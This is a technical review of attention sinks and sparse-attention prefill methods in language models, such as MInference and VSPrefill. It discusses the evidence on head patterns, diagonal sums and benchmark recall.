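| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each component separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by a factor of 7 to 40, but the sinks remained and the models predicted text as well as before. Sinks can therefore form through massive activations, but they form in another way in models trained without them.

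Activation size was also only weakly related to the number of sinks in models with standard normalization. Turning off weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Training on twice as much text roughly halved the largest activation but raised the sink ratio to 63.3%.

The size of each head mattered much more. With 8 components per query and key, only 4.1% of heads had a sink, compared with 46.0% at 128 components. The lower capacity of a model with smaller heads does not fully explain this difference, because a gap remained when Sun and colleagues kept the total number of components constant. The sink ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of size 8 and 52.1% with 16 heads of size 256. They suggest that small heads have too few components to separate the sink's key from all the others.

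The designs with larger heads also had lower perplexity, and poor training settings usually reduced the sink ratio. Sinks thus tend to accompany successful training, but this correlation does not show that they cause it.

### Does the sink prevent over-mixing?

The circuits explain how a head can do nothing, but not why training would so often favour this. Barbero and colleagues argue that doing nothing prevents over-mixing. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeating this over many layers can make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) compares this to dollops of paint merging into one colour under repeated brushing.

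Barbero and colleagues derived a limit on how much a small change to one token can affect the final vector of another. Information can travel between the two tokens by many routes, passing through a different sequence of tokens in successive layers. The limit is proportional to

the sum over all routes of ᾱ₁ × ᾱ₂ × ... × ᾱ_L

where L is the number of layers and each ᾱ is the attention weight along one step of the route, added up over heads, plus an allowance for information that stays at the same token. Suppose a sink takes 80% of the weight in every head and the rest shrinks in proportion. A route that moves between tokens in three layers then contributes only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of what it did before. The first token is well suited to this role because the causal mask stops it from receiving the change and passing it on. The formula gives an upper limit and ignores the way a change to one token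 can alter the attention weights themselves.

Barbero and colleagues tested this effect in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and comparing how far the change spread with and without BOS. Without BOS, attention became more even and the change affected the other tokens' vectors much more.

If sinks control mixing, longer texts and larger models should need more of them. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became more common as the training sequences got longer. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave BOS an average attention weight above 0.8 was 46.0% at 8 billion parameters, 73.5% at 70 billion and 78.3% at 405 billion. These are some of the few measurements from very large models.

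The no-op account also predicts these trends, since a longer text contains more tokens irrelevant to a given head, and a larger model may have more specialized heads. The two accounts are compatible, because a head that adds nothing to a token's representation also doesn't mix in information from other tokens. It is less clear whether models need the sink to avoid over-mixing.

Another experiment by Barbero and colleagues casts doubt on that stronger claim. They trained 120-million-parameter models in which each token could attend only to its own document. At a threshold of 0.3, 28.2% of heads had a sink without BOS, compared with 90.6% when BOS was always in the first position. Yet both models had a validation loss of 2.67. At least at this size and a training length of 2,048 tokens, a model could reach the same loss with far fewer sinks.

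When Barbero and colleagues removed BOS from the model that had always seen it in training, the sinks disappeared and the loss jumped to 7.78. Gemma's reaction to losing BOS may be partly the same kind of breakdown. Removing the token shows that a trained model depends on it, but not that a model trained without it would over-mix.

### Learned sinks and gates

If heads use the first token to avoid adding information, giving them another way to do so should reduce the attention weights in the first column. Xiao and colleagues tried two methods in models with 160 million parameters. The first put a sink token, a placeholder with a learned vector, before every training text. The second added 1 to the softmax denominator. This is equivalent to adding a token whose logit is always 0 and whose value vector is zero, so the weights on the real tokens in a row can sum to less than 1.

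| Model | No first tokens kept | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The numbers are perplexities with a cache of 1,024 tokens. In the last row, the first token is the learned sink. Keeping only that token gave the best result, so it had taken over the role of several ordinary first tokens. The learned sink also made the model more fragile if the cache lost that token.

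Adding 1 to the softmax denominator did not replace the first-token sink, possibly because the extra 1 corresponds to a logit fixed at 0. For the extra 1 to receive 90% of a row's weight when 1,000 tokens have equal logits, each of those logits would have to be about −9.1. A trained model can instead give the first token a high logit, so the others don't have to be so low.

Gated attention, a more flexible method, multiplies each component of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. When these numbers are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. Qiu and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a model with 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that without gates, the first token received an average of 46.7%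 of the attention across all layers, and 83% in one layer. With a separate gate for each head, the first token's average share fell to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94.

A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. A shared gate cannot turn off one head while leaving another on, so the sink would still have been useful for many heads. This is good evidence for the no-op account, although preventing over-mixing could still be the reason doing nothing helps.

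Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Sun and colleagues also found that gates based on the current token's vector sharply reduced the sink ratio in their 7-billion-parameter model. Rizwan and colleagues saw no such reduction in models with about 1 million parameters, which may be too small. The same group notes that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of first-token attention, so it is unclear whether the reduction holds at that scale.

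A heavy early column also appears with sparse attention, in which each query reads only part of the text. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a design that selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query, which they tested at 109 billion parameters. Nearly every query selects the same early block, so they had to divide the work on that block to keep it from slowing down the GPU. They do not report which of the block's 128 tokens attracts the attention.

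### Whether a sink can store information

Some researchers think that, besides taking up unused attention weight, a sink stores information about the whole text that the model retrieves later. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) cites OutRo, a method for models that process audio and video, as support for the idea that sinks carry global information.

In an ordinary language model, the causal mask prevents the first token from attending to any other token. A later sink, such as a full stop, can attend to the tokens before it. But if it has massive activations, normalization shrinks most of the information specific to that text before the model computes the sink's key and value. A little may remain, and models that form sinks without massive activations could behave differently.

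Zhu and colleagues let the first token, BOS, attend to the whole prompt by removing the mask from row 1 in a single layer during prefill. Later tokens could then read a summary of the prompt from BOS. In four vision-language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over step-by-step prompting alone. These gains are small, about the size of the baseline's standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues also note that relaxing the mask by itself produced only marginal gains in the OutRo experiments.

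The first column can thus deliver information that an intervention puts there, but this doesn't show that ordinary models store information in it. The change also weakened the sink and moved attention toward the prompt. This fits the no-op account, because a token with useful content is a worse place to put unused weight. However, the new information also changed the token's key, which could by itself have reduced the attention it received.

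## MInference: how patterns differ across heads, layers, prompts and models

StreamingLLM keeps only the first few and the most recent tokens in every head, which leaves out too much during prefill. To make prefill faster, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MInference 1.0*, sorted heads by the pattern in their attention matrices and gave each head a mask to match. On one A100 GPU, MInference cut the time a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took to process a million-token prompt from 30 minutes to 3 minutes.

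### The same columns on another prompt

In an attention matrix from LLaMA-3-8B for a 128K-token prompt, the 4,096 heaviest columns, about 3% of the total, held 96.8% of the attention weight. When Jiang and colleagues checked the same column positions on a different prompt of the same length, those columns held 83.7%.

Even attention again gives a baseline. If every row spread its weight evenly over n tokens, the heaviest m columns would be the first m, and their share would be about

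(m/n) × (1 + ln(n/m))

which is 14% for these numbers. Columns chosen on the wrong prompt therefore still captured about six times as much as even attention would give them, so much of the structure carries over. Part of it is probably the attention sink, which sits at position 1 in every prompt. The 83.7% does not separate the first column from the others, so it may say little about how well the rest transfer.

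The remaining attention weight depends on the text. The share of weight missed rose from 3.2% with columns chosen for the same prompt to 16.3% with columns chosen for another prompt. The omitted columns could easily contain a fact that the model has to look up.

### Three shapes

In an A-shape head, the attention weight lies on the first tokens and on a window of recent ones, and these positions are the same for every prompt. A plot of the attention matrix shows them as a dark left edge and a dark main diagonal, a little like the two legs of an A.

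A vertical-slash head has vertical lines at particular tokens, which may be far from the left edge, and slash lines at particular offsets, which may be far from the main diagonal. Jiang and colleagues say the positions of both kinds of line change with the text. Some slash lines must keep their offsets, though, because they still appear in Cheng and colleagues' averages over many prompts.

Block-sparse heads have scattered clusters of weight. In a 128K-token prompt, a non-zero weight was typically around 5 positions from its nearest neighbours. Within a cluster, neighbouring queries attend to neighbouring keys for only a short stretch, so covering the cluster with a full column or diagonal would be wasteful.

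These definitions overlap. A window of recent tokens is also a set of adjacent slash lines at offsets 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the first tokens' columns are vertical lines. Chen describes the vertical-slash pattern as a generalization of the A-shape.

### How a head gets its label

MInference assigns one shape to each head before the model is used. It searches six candidate masks, sized so that each needs about the same amount of GPU computation.

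| Shape | Candidates |
|---|---|
| A-shape | First 1,024 tokens and 4,096 most recent |
| Vertical-slash | 30 columns and 2,048 diagonals |
| | 100 columns and 1,800 diagonals |
| | 500 columns and 1,500 diagonals |
| | 3,000 columns and 200 diagonals |
| Block-sparse | 100 blocks of keys for each block of queries, with 64 tokens per block |

The search runs each head with full attention and with every candidate, then keeps the candidate whose output is closest to full attention's output. Comparing outputs also takes the value vectors into account. Jiang and colleagues ran the search in about 15 minutes on a single synthetic prompt of 30,000 tokens, in which the model had to find the value belonging to a key.

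More than 90% of heads were labelled vertical-slash. The block-sparse heads were mainly in several middle and later layers, and the A-shape heads in the middle layers. The distribution varied slightly between models. The labels were stable enough for Jiang's group to reuse one set for two versions of LLaMA-3-8B, with context windows of 262K and 1 million tokens.

The 90% figure counts labels, which depend on the candidate patterns available. Four of the six candidates are vertical-slash, and that shape can imitate an A-shape with a shorter window. A larger compute budget or a fourth shape would probably change some labels even if the model stayed the same. The labels also don't record how much better the chosen pattern fit than the alternatives. Each label identifies the best-fitting of three templates on one prompt at one budget, which is much weaker evidence than showing that heads fall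 into three natural kinds.

How similar attention matrices are described depends heavily on the template. *SampleAttention* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) built masks from vertical lines and a local window, and named these "column stripes" and "local windows" as the two main patterns. It mentioned diagonal structures only as an addition, seen in less sparse heads.

### Estimating the lines from the last 64 queries

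The offline search sets how many columns and diagonals a vertical-slash head may use. For each new prompt, MInference must then locate them without computing the full attention matrix. It computes attention weights for only the last 64 queries, about 0.1% of the entries the causal mask permits at 128K tokens. It sums these weights along each column and diagonal and selects the ones with the largest sums. It then computes attention for the whole prompt on only the selected columns and diagonals.

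The last two rows of the earlier five-token example can stand in for the last 64.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | |
| Row 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Column sum | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The diagonal sums for offsets 0 to 4 are 0.10, 1.00, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.40. If the method can keep only one column and one diagonal, it picks column 1 and offset 1, which both run through the whole matrix. In row 5 this leaves weights of 0.40 and 0.50, which softmax rescales to 0.44 and 0.56.

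If there were room for a second diagonal, the search would pick offset 3, even though no slash line lies there. Nearly all of the 0.42 comes from the one entry where that diagonal crosses column 1. The same thing can happen with 64 rows. A token that receives a weight w from every query adds 64w to its column's sum, but also adds w to each of 64 diagonals. A true slash line with the same weight has a sum of 64w, so it ranks far above these crossings. However, the search selects between 200 and 2,048 diagonals, and once the true slash lines run out, crossings can fill the remaining places. The number of diagonals that MInference selects therefore doesn't indicate how many slash lines a head has.

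The method also assumes that the last 64 queries attend to the same lines as the rest of the prompt, so it will miss a token that matters only to queries in the middle of the text. SampleAttention avoids this by sampling 5% of the rows at regular intervals through the prompt. This takes more compute, since 5% would be about 6,500 rows at 128K tokens.

### What happens when the model computes only some of the lines

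Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on InfiniteBench, ten tasks with an average length of about 214,000 tokens. The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B-262K. In number retrieval, the model has to find a number hidden in irrelevant text, and in key-value retrieval, it has to find one value in a long list of similar entries.

| Entries computed during prefill | Average score | Number retrieval | Key-value retrieval |
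|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.2 | 100.0 | 14.4 |
| MInference | 38.8 | 100.0 | 12.8 |
| MInference with fixed line and block positions | 31.9 | 96.3 | 0.2 |
| Vertical-slash in every head | 37.1 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Slash lines and one column | 35.9 | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Vertical lines and one diagonal | 18.6 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| Block-sparse in every head | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| A-shape in every head | 23.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

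Fixed positions lower the score only slightly in number retrieval but almost to zero in key-value retrieval. This fits the two recall figures, since a mask from another prompt keeps most of the attention weight but can miss the entry needed to answer the question. The drop also differs between models. In Yi-9B-200K, fixed positions reduced the number retrieval score from 100.0 to 38.5.

Columns alone could hold 96.8% of the attention weight in the earlier measurement, yet a model with vertical lines and one diagonal scored about half as well as one with slash lines and one column. The single column is probably the attention sink in many heads, and adjacent slash lines cover the recent tokens, so the slash-only version already contains much of an A-shape. It did far better than the A-shape on number retrieval, perhaps because of the crossings described above. If the final queries attend to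 a hidden number, the diagonals through it can rank highly and, once selected, let those queries reach it. Jiang's group did not test this explanation.

MInference also matched full attention on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with an average benchmark score of 47.3 against 46.5. This extends the evidence beyond the usual range of model sizes, but it does not show that the larger model's heads divide among the three shapes in the same proportions.

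### Comparisons that rest on pictures

The offline search labels each head once, so it cannot show how a head's pattern changes. Several groups have compared attention plots directly. Chen published six plots. One shows a reference head from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the other five show a head in the same KV group, a head in another group, a deeper layer, a different prompt and a head from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Only the plot of the head in the same KV group looks much like the reference.

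The comparison between models is hard to interpret. A head in Qwen has no counterpart in Llama, and two heads in the same model can also look very different, so one picture from each model can't show whether a difference comes from the models or from the choice of heads. Chen doesn't say how many heads fit each of these comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues plotted randomly chosen heads from seven layers of ChatGLM2-6B on a text of 61K tokens. Choosing at random gives some protection against picking the clearest examples. In each row, they kept just enough of the largest weights to reach at least 95% of the row's total. Column stripes and local windows appeared in most of the heads, though this too is a judgement by eye.

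Attention patterns may also change with text length. *DAM* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows three heads of LLaMA-3.2-3B at lengths from 32 to 256 tokens. In a layer 11 head, a sliding window is clear at 32 and 64 tokens but gone by 256. In a layer 12 head, irregular diagonals appear between 64 and 128 tokens but do not last. The vertical lines in a layer 26 head stay in place as the text grows.

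Because of the causal mask, adding text leaves the existing rows of the attention matrix unchanged, so the first 64 rows of a 256-token matrix are the same as the 64-token matrix for the same text. The window that seems to disappear in the longer matrix must therefore still be present in those rows. Either it did not continue into the later rows, or it became hard to see because the first 64 rows took up only a quarter of the plot's height. Three chosen heads at these lengths are also weak evidence about prompts of 100,000 tokens.

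Colour scales can hide or reveal lines in the same data. Zhang and colleagues compared nine ways of scaling average weights and preferred the Box-Cox transformation, which at their setting is equivalent to plotting about twice the square root of each weight. Weights of 0.25 and 0.01 become 1.0 and 0.2, so a 25-fold difference shrinks to a fivefold one. In some heads, this revealed diagonals that were invisible in the plain averages. A head that appears to have no slash lines may therefore have faint ones that are hidden because its heaviest column set the colour scale.

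Jiang and colleagues' pictures are enough to show that vertical and slash lines exist in the encoder of Flan-UL2, a T5-type model. Tokens in that encoder can attend in both directions, so neither kind of line requires a causal mask.

### Counts across heads and text lengths

Zhu and colleagues also measured how many entries each head needs. Their sparsity degree is the largest share of the permitted entries that a mask can drop while every row keeps at least a chosen share α of its weight:

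SD(α) = max [1 − (entries kept)/(n²/2)]

This is a stricter test than attention recall, which averages over rows and can hide a few that have lost nearly everything.

At α = 0.95, most layers of ChatGLM2-6B and InternLM2-7B had an average sparsity above 90%, but individual heads varied widely. On a 90K-token text, the sparsest head could drop 99.8% of its entries, while one head in the first layer could drop only 27.4%.

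The next table shows how well vertical lines cover three heads of ChatGLM2-6B at 61K tokens. Each mask also includes a local window, and the numbers are the attention weight kept in the worst-covered row.

| Head | Heaviest 5% of columns | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 0 | 17.85% | 29.49% | 47.09% | 71.19% |
| Layer 13, head 0 | 80.57% | 86.33% | 92.09% | 97.07% |
| Layer 13, head 13 | 98.63% | 99.02% | 99.41% | 99.76% |

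A few columns and a window describe the third head almost completely but describe the first one badly. The two heads in layer 13 also differ, so an average over the layer would not describe either one accurately. The measurements are exact but cover only three heads.

Sparsity rose with text length. On a task that hides one sentence in a long text, ChatGLM2-6B's average sparsity at α = 0.95 increased from 88.00% at 4K tokens to 95.84% at 128K. The average number of entries needed per query still grew, from about 250 to about 2,700.

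### Differences between layers

Entropy is a simpler measure of how widely attention spreads. For one row of weights it is

H = −Σ A[i,j] ln A[i,j]

and e^H is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight evenly. Dangal and Shakya averaged entropy over queries and texts in each layer of several small models, using Wikipedia passages cut to 512 tokens. The last column converts their values into token counts.

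| Model | Layer | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 3.91 | 50 |
| OPT-1.3B | 23 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8 | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 14 | 1.02 | 2.8 |

Attention narrows steadily with depth in OPT, but in LLaMA it is narrow in early layers, spreads out in the middle and narrows again. Dangal and Shakya call this profile W-shaped and interpret it as local processing followed by broader integration. Entropy alone cannot support this interpretation, because it is near zero both for a head that attends only to the sink and for one that attends only to the previous token. The two models also differ in depth, training data and position encoding, so the comparison does not show what causes the difference in their profiles.

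In *TriangleMix*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a difference between shallow and deep layers that does not show up in the attention weights. They divided the attention matrix into three regions: the first tokens and a local window, the remaining entries in the last 128 rows, and everything else, which they call the middle. For the last two regions, they measured the average weight and how much small changes in the weights would affect the model's answer.

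For the second measure, they multiplied every attention weight by a number θ, set to 1 so that the weights stayed the same, and computed the derivative of the correct token's output score with respect to θ. The test used 100 key-value retrieval prompts of about 2,000 tokens. Average weights were similar in the middle and in the last rows, but the derivatives were much larger in the last rows. The derivatives for the middle fell sharply between layers 10 and 20 in two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and after layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

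The derivatives average positive and negative values, which can cancel, so a small average is weak evidence by itself. He et al. therefore removed the middle region from the deeper layers and ran RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At 64K tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 99.7% of its score when they left the middle region intact only up to layer 12 of 32. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed it up to layer 20 of 28 to keep 97.9%. Removing the region from every layer lowered Llama's average score across context lengths from 90.4 to 72.7.

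He's group suggests that the middle of the matrix matters less in deep layers because a model is trained to predict every token of a text, while prefill needs only the prediction after the last prompt token. Work that serves predictions inside the prompt is therefore wasted. They tested this on 100 Wikipedia articles by masking the middle entries for queries 512 to 1,024 in the last 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Perplexity rose from 8.02 to 8.34 on the 128 tokens just after the masked rows, but only from 7.79 to 7.81 on tokens 1,920 to 2,048.

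This may also be why MInference loses so little by estimating its lines from the last 64 queries. In deep layers, a line that matters only to queries in the middle of the prompt contributes little to the answer. When He and colleagues replaced MInference's masks in the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their own, which drop the middle entirely, the average RULER score was 89.9, versus 89.8 for MInference alone.

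## VSPrefill: summing attention along diagonals in Qwen3-4B

MInference uses the last 64 rows of the attention matrix to estimate which columns and diagonals to compute for the whole prompt. VSPrefill, which Chen describes in a single-author preprint, uses every row, but only in training. A modified attention kernel sums the full matrix along its columns and diagonals, and a small network learns to predict the sums. At inference, the network's predictions determine which columns and diagonals the model computes. The diagonal sums also show which offsets get the most attention in each head, although a large sum can have several causes.

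### From a matrix to two vectors

Like FlashAttention, Chen's kernel processes the attention matrix in blocks, or tiles. Before discarding a tile, it adds each weight to two running totals, one for the weight's column and one for its diagonal.

In the five-token example from the first section, the tile for queries 4 and 5 and keys 1 and 2 looks like this:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
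| Row 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Column 1 gains 0.80 and column 2 gains 0.07. Two entries lie at offset 3 (row 4 to token 1, and row 5 to token 2), so the offset-3 diagonal gains 0.42. Offset 2 gains 0.05 and offset 4 gains 0.40. After processing every tile, the kernel divides each total by n, which is 5 here. The shares for columns 1 to 5 are then 0.60, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.01, and the shares for offsets 0 to 4 are 0.28, 0.46, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.08.

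Softmax complicates this because FlashAttention has to rescale a row whenever a new tile changes its total. A column sum mixes many rows that need different rescaling, so the kernel can't correct it afterwards. One solution is to process the tiles twice, first to find the row totals and then to add up the normalized weights. Chen's description of the kernel does not cover this step.

For 128,000 tokens, the kernel stores 256,000 numbers instead of 16.4 billion. *SeerAttention* (2024) describes a similar kernel that keeps more detail by storing the largest weight in each 64-by-64 block, or about 4 million numbers at this length. These maxima show roughly where along a diagonal the weight lies, but a block with one large weight looks the same as a block full of them. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) adapts the idea to decoding and also takes the maximum over the query heads in each KV group.

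Chen's network, the VSIndexer, has to predict the two vectors without access to the attention matrix. It takes each token's RoPE-rotated key and its value, passes them through a layer of 1,024 units, and produces one column score and one diagonal score per token. Softmax then turns each set of scores into shares. Chen trained the network on texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens and left the language model itself unchanged. Training took less than six hours on one GPU for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

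At inference, VSPrefill selects the smallest set of columns whose predicted shares together reach a threshold, then does the same for diagonals. *FlexPrefill* (2025) applies a similar rule to estimated attention weights, without training a predictor.

As the formulas are written, the network computes each offset's score from a single token's key and value. The key's rotation encodes that token's position, so the network can learn that offset 500, for example, is usually heavy. It has much less information for identifying an offset that is heavy in only one prompt.

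### Offsets and heads in the first layer

Chen plotted diagonal sums for the first layer (layer 0) of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LongBench as a heatmap, with offsets along the horizontal axis and a row for each head. A slash line in the attention matrix therefore becomes a vertical band in the heatmap. This band is easy to confuse with the vertical lines that heavy hitters form in the attention matrix.

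The plot has a bright band near offset 0 and several narrow bands at long offsets. Attention to recent tokens probably explains much of the first band, though uniform attention would also give the shortest offsets the largest sums. The distant bands are better evidence of slash lines, because the sums for uniform attention decline smoothly with distance. Chen attributes them to RoPE, using a derivation that assumes Gaussian queries and keys.

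The distant bands recur in several heads of the same KV group. These heads share keys, so the recurrence is weaker evidence than it would be in unrelated heads.

The heatmap covers only the first layer of one model. That layer is unusual because attention has not yet mixed information between tokens, so a token's key depends only on the token and its position. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations that help produce sinks appear only in the second layer. If Qwen3-4B behaves similarly, its first-layer heatmap may be less affected by sinks than a deeper layer's would be.

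### One total, different patterns

A diagonal's sum does not show how its weight is distributed. If 1,000 entries add up to 10, each could be 0.01, or ten could be 1 and the rest 0.

A repeated passage could produce the ten large weights. If a ten-word passage occurs twice in a text, a head that matches each word to its earlier copy attends over the same distance ten times. The head is responding to the content, and in another text the repeat would fall at a different offset or not occur at all.

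In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 1,000 tokens twice in a row to find induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the second copy, the token these heads attend to was always 999 positions back. Bajaj and colleagues scored each head by its average attention weight over 999 such pairs. The diagonal at offset 999 has 1,001 entries in this prompt, so the induction score is almost identical to the diagonal's average. With a list of 500 tokens, the same behaviour would produce a line at offset 499.

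The average induction score across heads ranged from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in the base version of Mistral-7B. These values are surprisingly high given how much attention weight first-token sinks usually receive, but the experiment clearly shows a slash line whose offset comes from the prompt.

The ambiguity matters more when a researcher takes a large diagonal sum as evidence that a head gives more weight to tokens at a fixed distance than when a method only has to choose which diagonals to compute. In the example, computing the 1,000 entries on either diagonal adds 10 to the attention weight that the mask keeps.

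### How a sink leaks into every diagonal

As in the five-token example, a vertical line adds to the diagonals it crosses. If every later token gives token 1 a weight of 0.5, the sum at every offset Δ above 0 gains 0.5. In a text of N tokens that diagonal has N − Δ entries, so its average rises by

0.5/(N − Δ)

The table uses 6,000 tokens, the text length in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

| Offset | Entries on the diagonal | Added to the average |
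|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,999 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0001 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| 5,500 | 500 | 0.001 |
| 5,900 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 5,999 | 1 | 0.5 |

The slash lines that Cheng and colleagues found at offsets above 1,000 averaged only about 0.001. The sink would add a tenth of that at offset 1,000 and an equal amount at offset 5,500. At larger offsets, it could make a slash line appear where none exists.

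In Chen's vectors, which use the same divisor for every diagonal, the sink adds the same small amount at almost every offset. Together these amounts make up about half of the diagonal total, though they don't create a false band. If the other half lies on a few slash lines, a method that keeps diagonals until it has 90% of the total would keep those lines and about 80% of all the other diagonals. The other diagonals would only cover their crossings with column 1, so keeping them recovers almost nothing if the mask already includes that column.

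VSPrefill can double count in this way because it chooses columns and diagonals separately. The trained network might reduce the waste by underestimating the small contributions.

Heavy hitters later in the text also inflate the diagonal sums. A heavy hitter at position 812 in a 6,000-token text adds to every diagonal from offset 0 to 5,188.

### The false peak at distance 100

Dangal and Shakya found an example of sink leakage. They measured how average attention declines with distance in 100 Wikipedia texts, each cut to at most 512 tokens. They sampled 30 query positions from each text and averaged the attention weight at each distance over all layers and heads. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

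| Distance | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 80 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0021 |
| 95 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0403 | 0.0291 |

For LLaMA and OPT, the weights at distance 100 are calculated from the percentage changes relative to distance 5 that Dangal and Shakya report. In LLaMA, attention appears to be almost four times as strong at distance 100 as at distance 5.

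They attribute the peak to the attention sink. At distance 100, their sampling scheme sometimes selected the first token, so they excluded that distance from their analysis.

A complete diagonal would have shown a much smaller effect. At offset 100 in a 512-token text, it has 412 entries, so a sink with a weight of 0.5 would raise its average by 0.0012. The actual rise in LLaMA between distances 95 and 100 was about 0.039, more than 30 times as much. To produce this rise, even if the first token always received a weight of 1, about 4% of the sampled pairs would have had to end on it, compared with one pair in 412 on the complete diagonal.

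The sampling must therefore have picked the first token far too often. Short texts could be the reason, because in a text of 101 tokens only the last token has 100 others before it. If every sampled query had at least 100 earlier tokens, the first token would always be at least 100 tokens away, which would also explain why the peak appears at exactly 100.

In all three models, attention also rises slightly between distances 80 and 95. Other tokens near the start of the text may contribute to this, so dropping distance 100 may not have removed the whole effect.

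### Separating slash lines from false ones

Leaving out positions 1 to 4, as Cheng and colleagues did, removes the leak from a first-token sink and would probably have removed most of the peak at distance 100. It does not remove the leak from a full stop or line break that becomes a heavy hitter later in the text.

Dividing by the number of entries adjusts for a diagonal's length but magnifies the leak at the farthest offsets. A plot of averages should therefore show how many entries each average includes, or stop before the diagonals become very short.

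A researcher can distinguish a continuous line from a few large weights by reporting the spread of weights along the diagonal. For the two diagonals that each sum to 10, the median is 0.01 for the even line and 0 for the one with ten large weights. Medians are awkward to compute inside a fused kernel, but a third running total could hold the sum of squared weights for each diagonal, which would be 0.1 for the even line and 10 for the ten large weights.

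Comparing prompts helps with repeated passages, unless a common template repeats the same words at the same distance in every prompt. Cheng and colleagues ruled out such repetition as the cause of slash lines at short offsets by also testing prompts of random tokens. But averaging over more prompts does not remove the leak from the first column.

### Attention recall and accuracy

Chen justifies using the sums by attention recall, the share of attention weight that the mask keeps. He plotted recall against accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Accuracy began to level off once recall passed 50%, and above 90% Chen found no difference from full attention.

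The plot covers only HotpotQA, which may be fairly tolerant of skipped tokens. StreamingLLM, which ignores most of a long prompt, still scored 35.83 on it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared with 57.61 for full attention. A task that depends on one exact entry can be less tolerant, as key-value retrieval was in the MInference experiments.

The next table gives the attention recall of VSPrefill and of a comparison method that Chen calls importance sampling.

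| Entries skipped | VSPrefill | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.50% | 66.33% |
| 90% | 88.48% | 57.36% |
| 95% | 83.68% | 46.57% |
| 99% | 72.15% | 27.78% |

At 99% sparsity, VSPrefill computes 1% of the attention entries and covers 72.15% of the attention weight, while a random 1% of entries would cover about 1%. A fixed mask with the first tokens and a local window would be a harder comparison. It might also score well at this sparsity because sinks and recent tokens receive so much attention, but Chen did not report recall for such a mask.

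The network's input made little difference to recall, which ranged from 91.08% with queries alone to 92.66% with keys and values. The training objective mattered more. With 70% of the entries skipped, recall was 92.65% when training minimized the KL divergence between the predicted and true shares, but 85.00% when it minimized the squared error.

### Benchmark results and the 98.35% figure

Chen compared VSPrefill with three other sparse methods on RULER, at text lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The averages cover six lengths.

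| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4K | Qwen3-4B, 128K | Qwen3-4B, average | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4K | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 128K | LLaMA-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 77.99 | 77.41 | 79.67 | 96.48 | 74.27 | 85.43 |
| StreamingLLM | 70.85 | 36.16 | 55.03 | 82.02 | 6.64 | 41.21 |
| FlexPrefill | 74.32 | 74.44 | 76.43 | 93.19 | 73.80 | 84.01 |
| SeerAttention | 77.10 | 64.45 | 76.38 | 93.83 | 72.29 | 84.00 |
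| VSPrefill | 77.46 | 75.15 | 78.61 | 96.67 | 72.76 | 84.70 |

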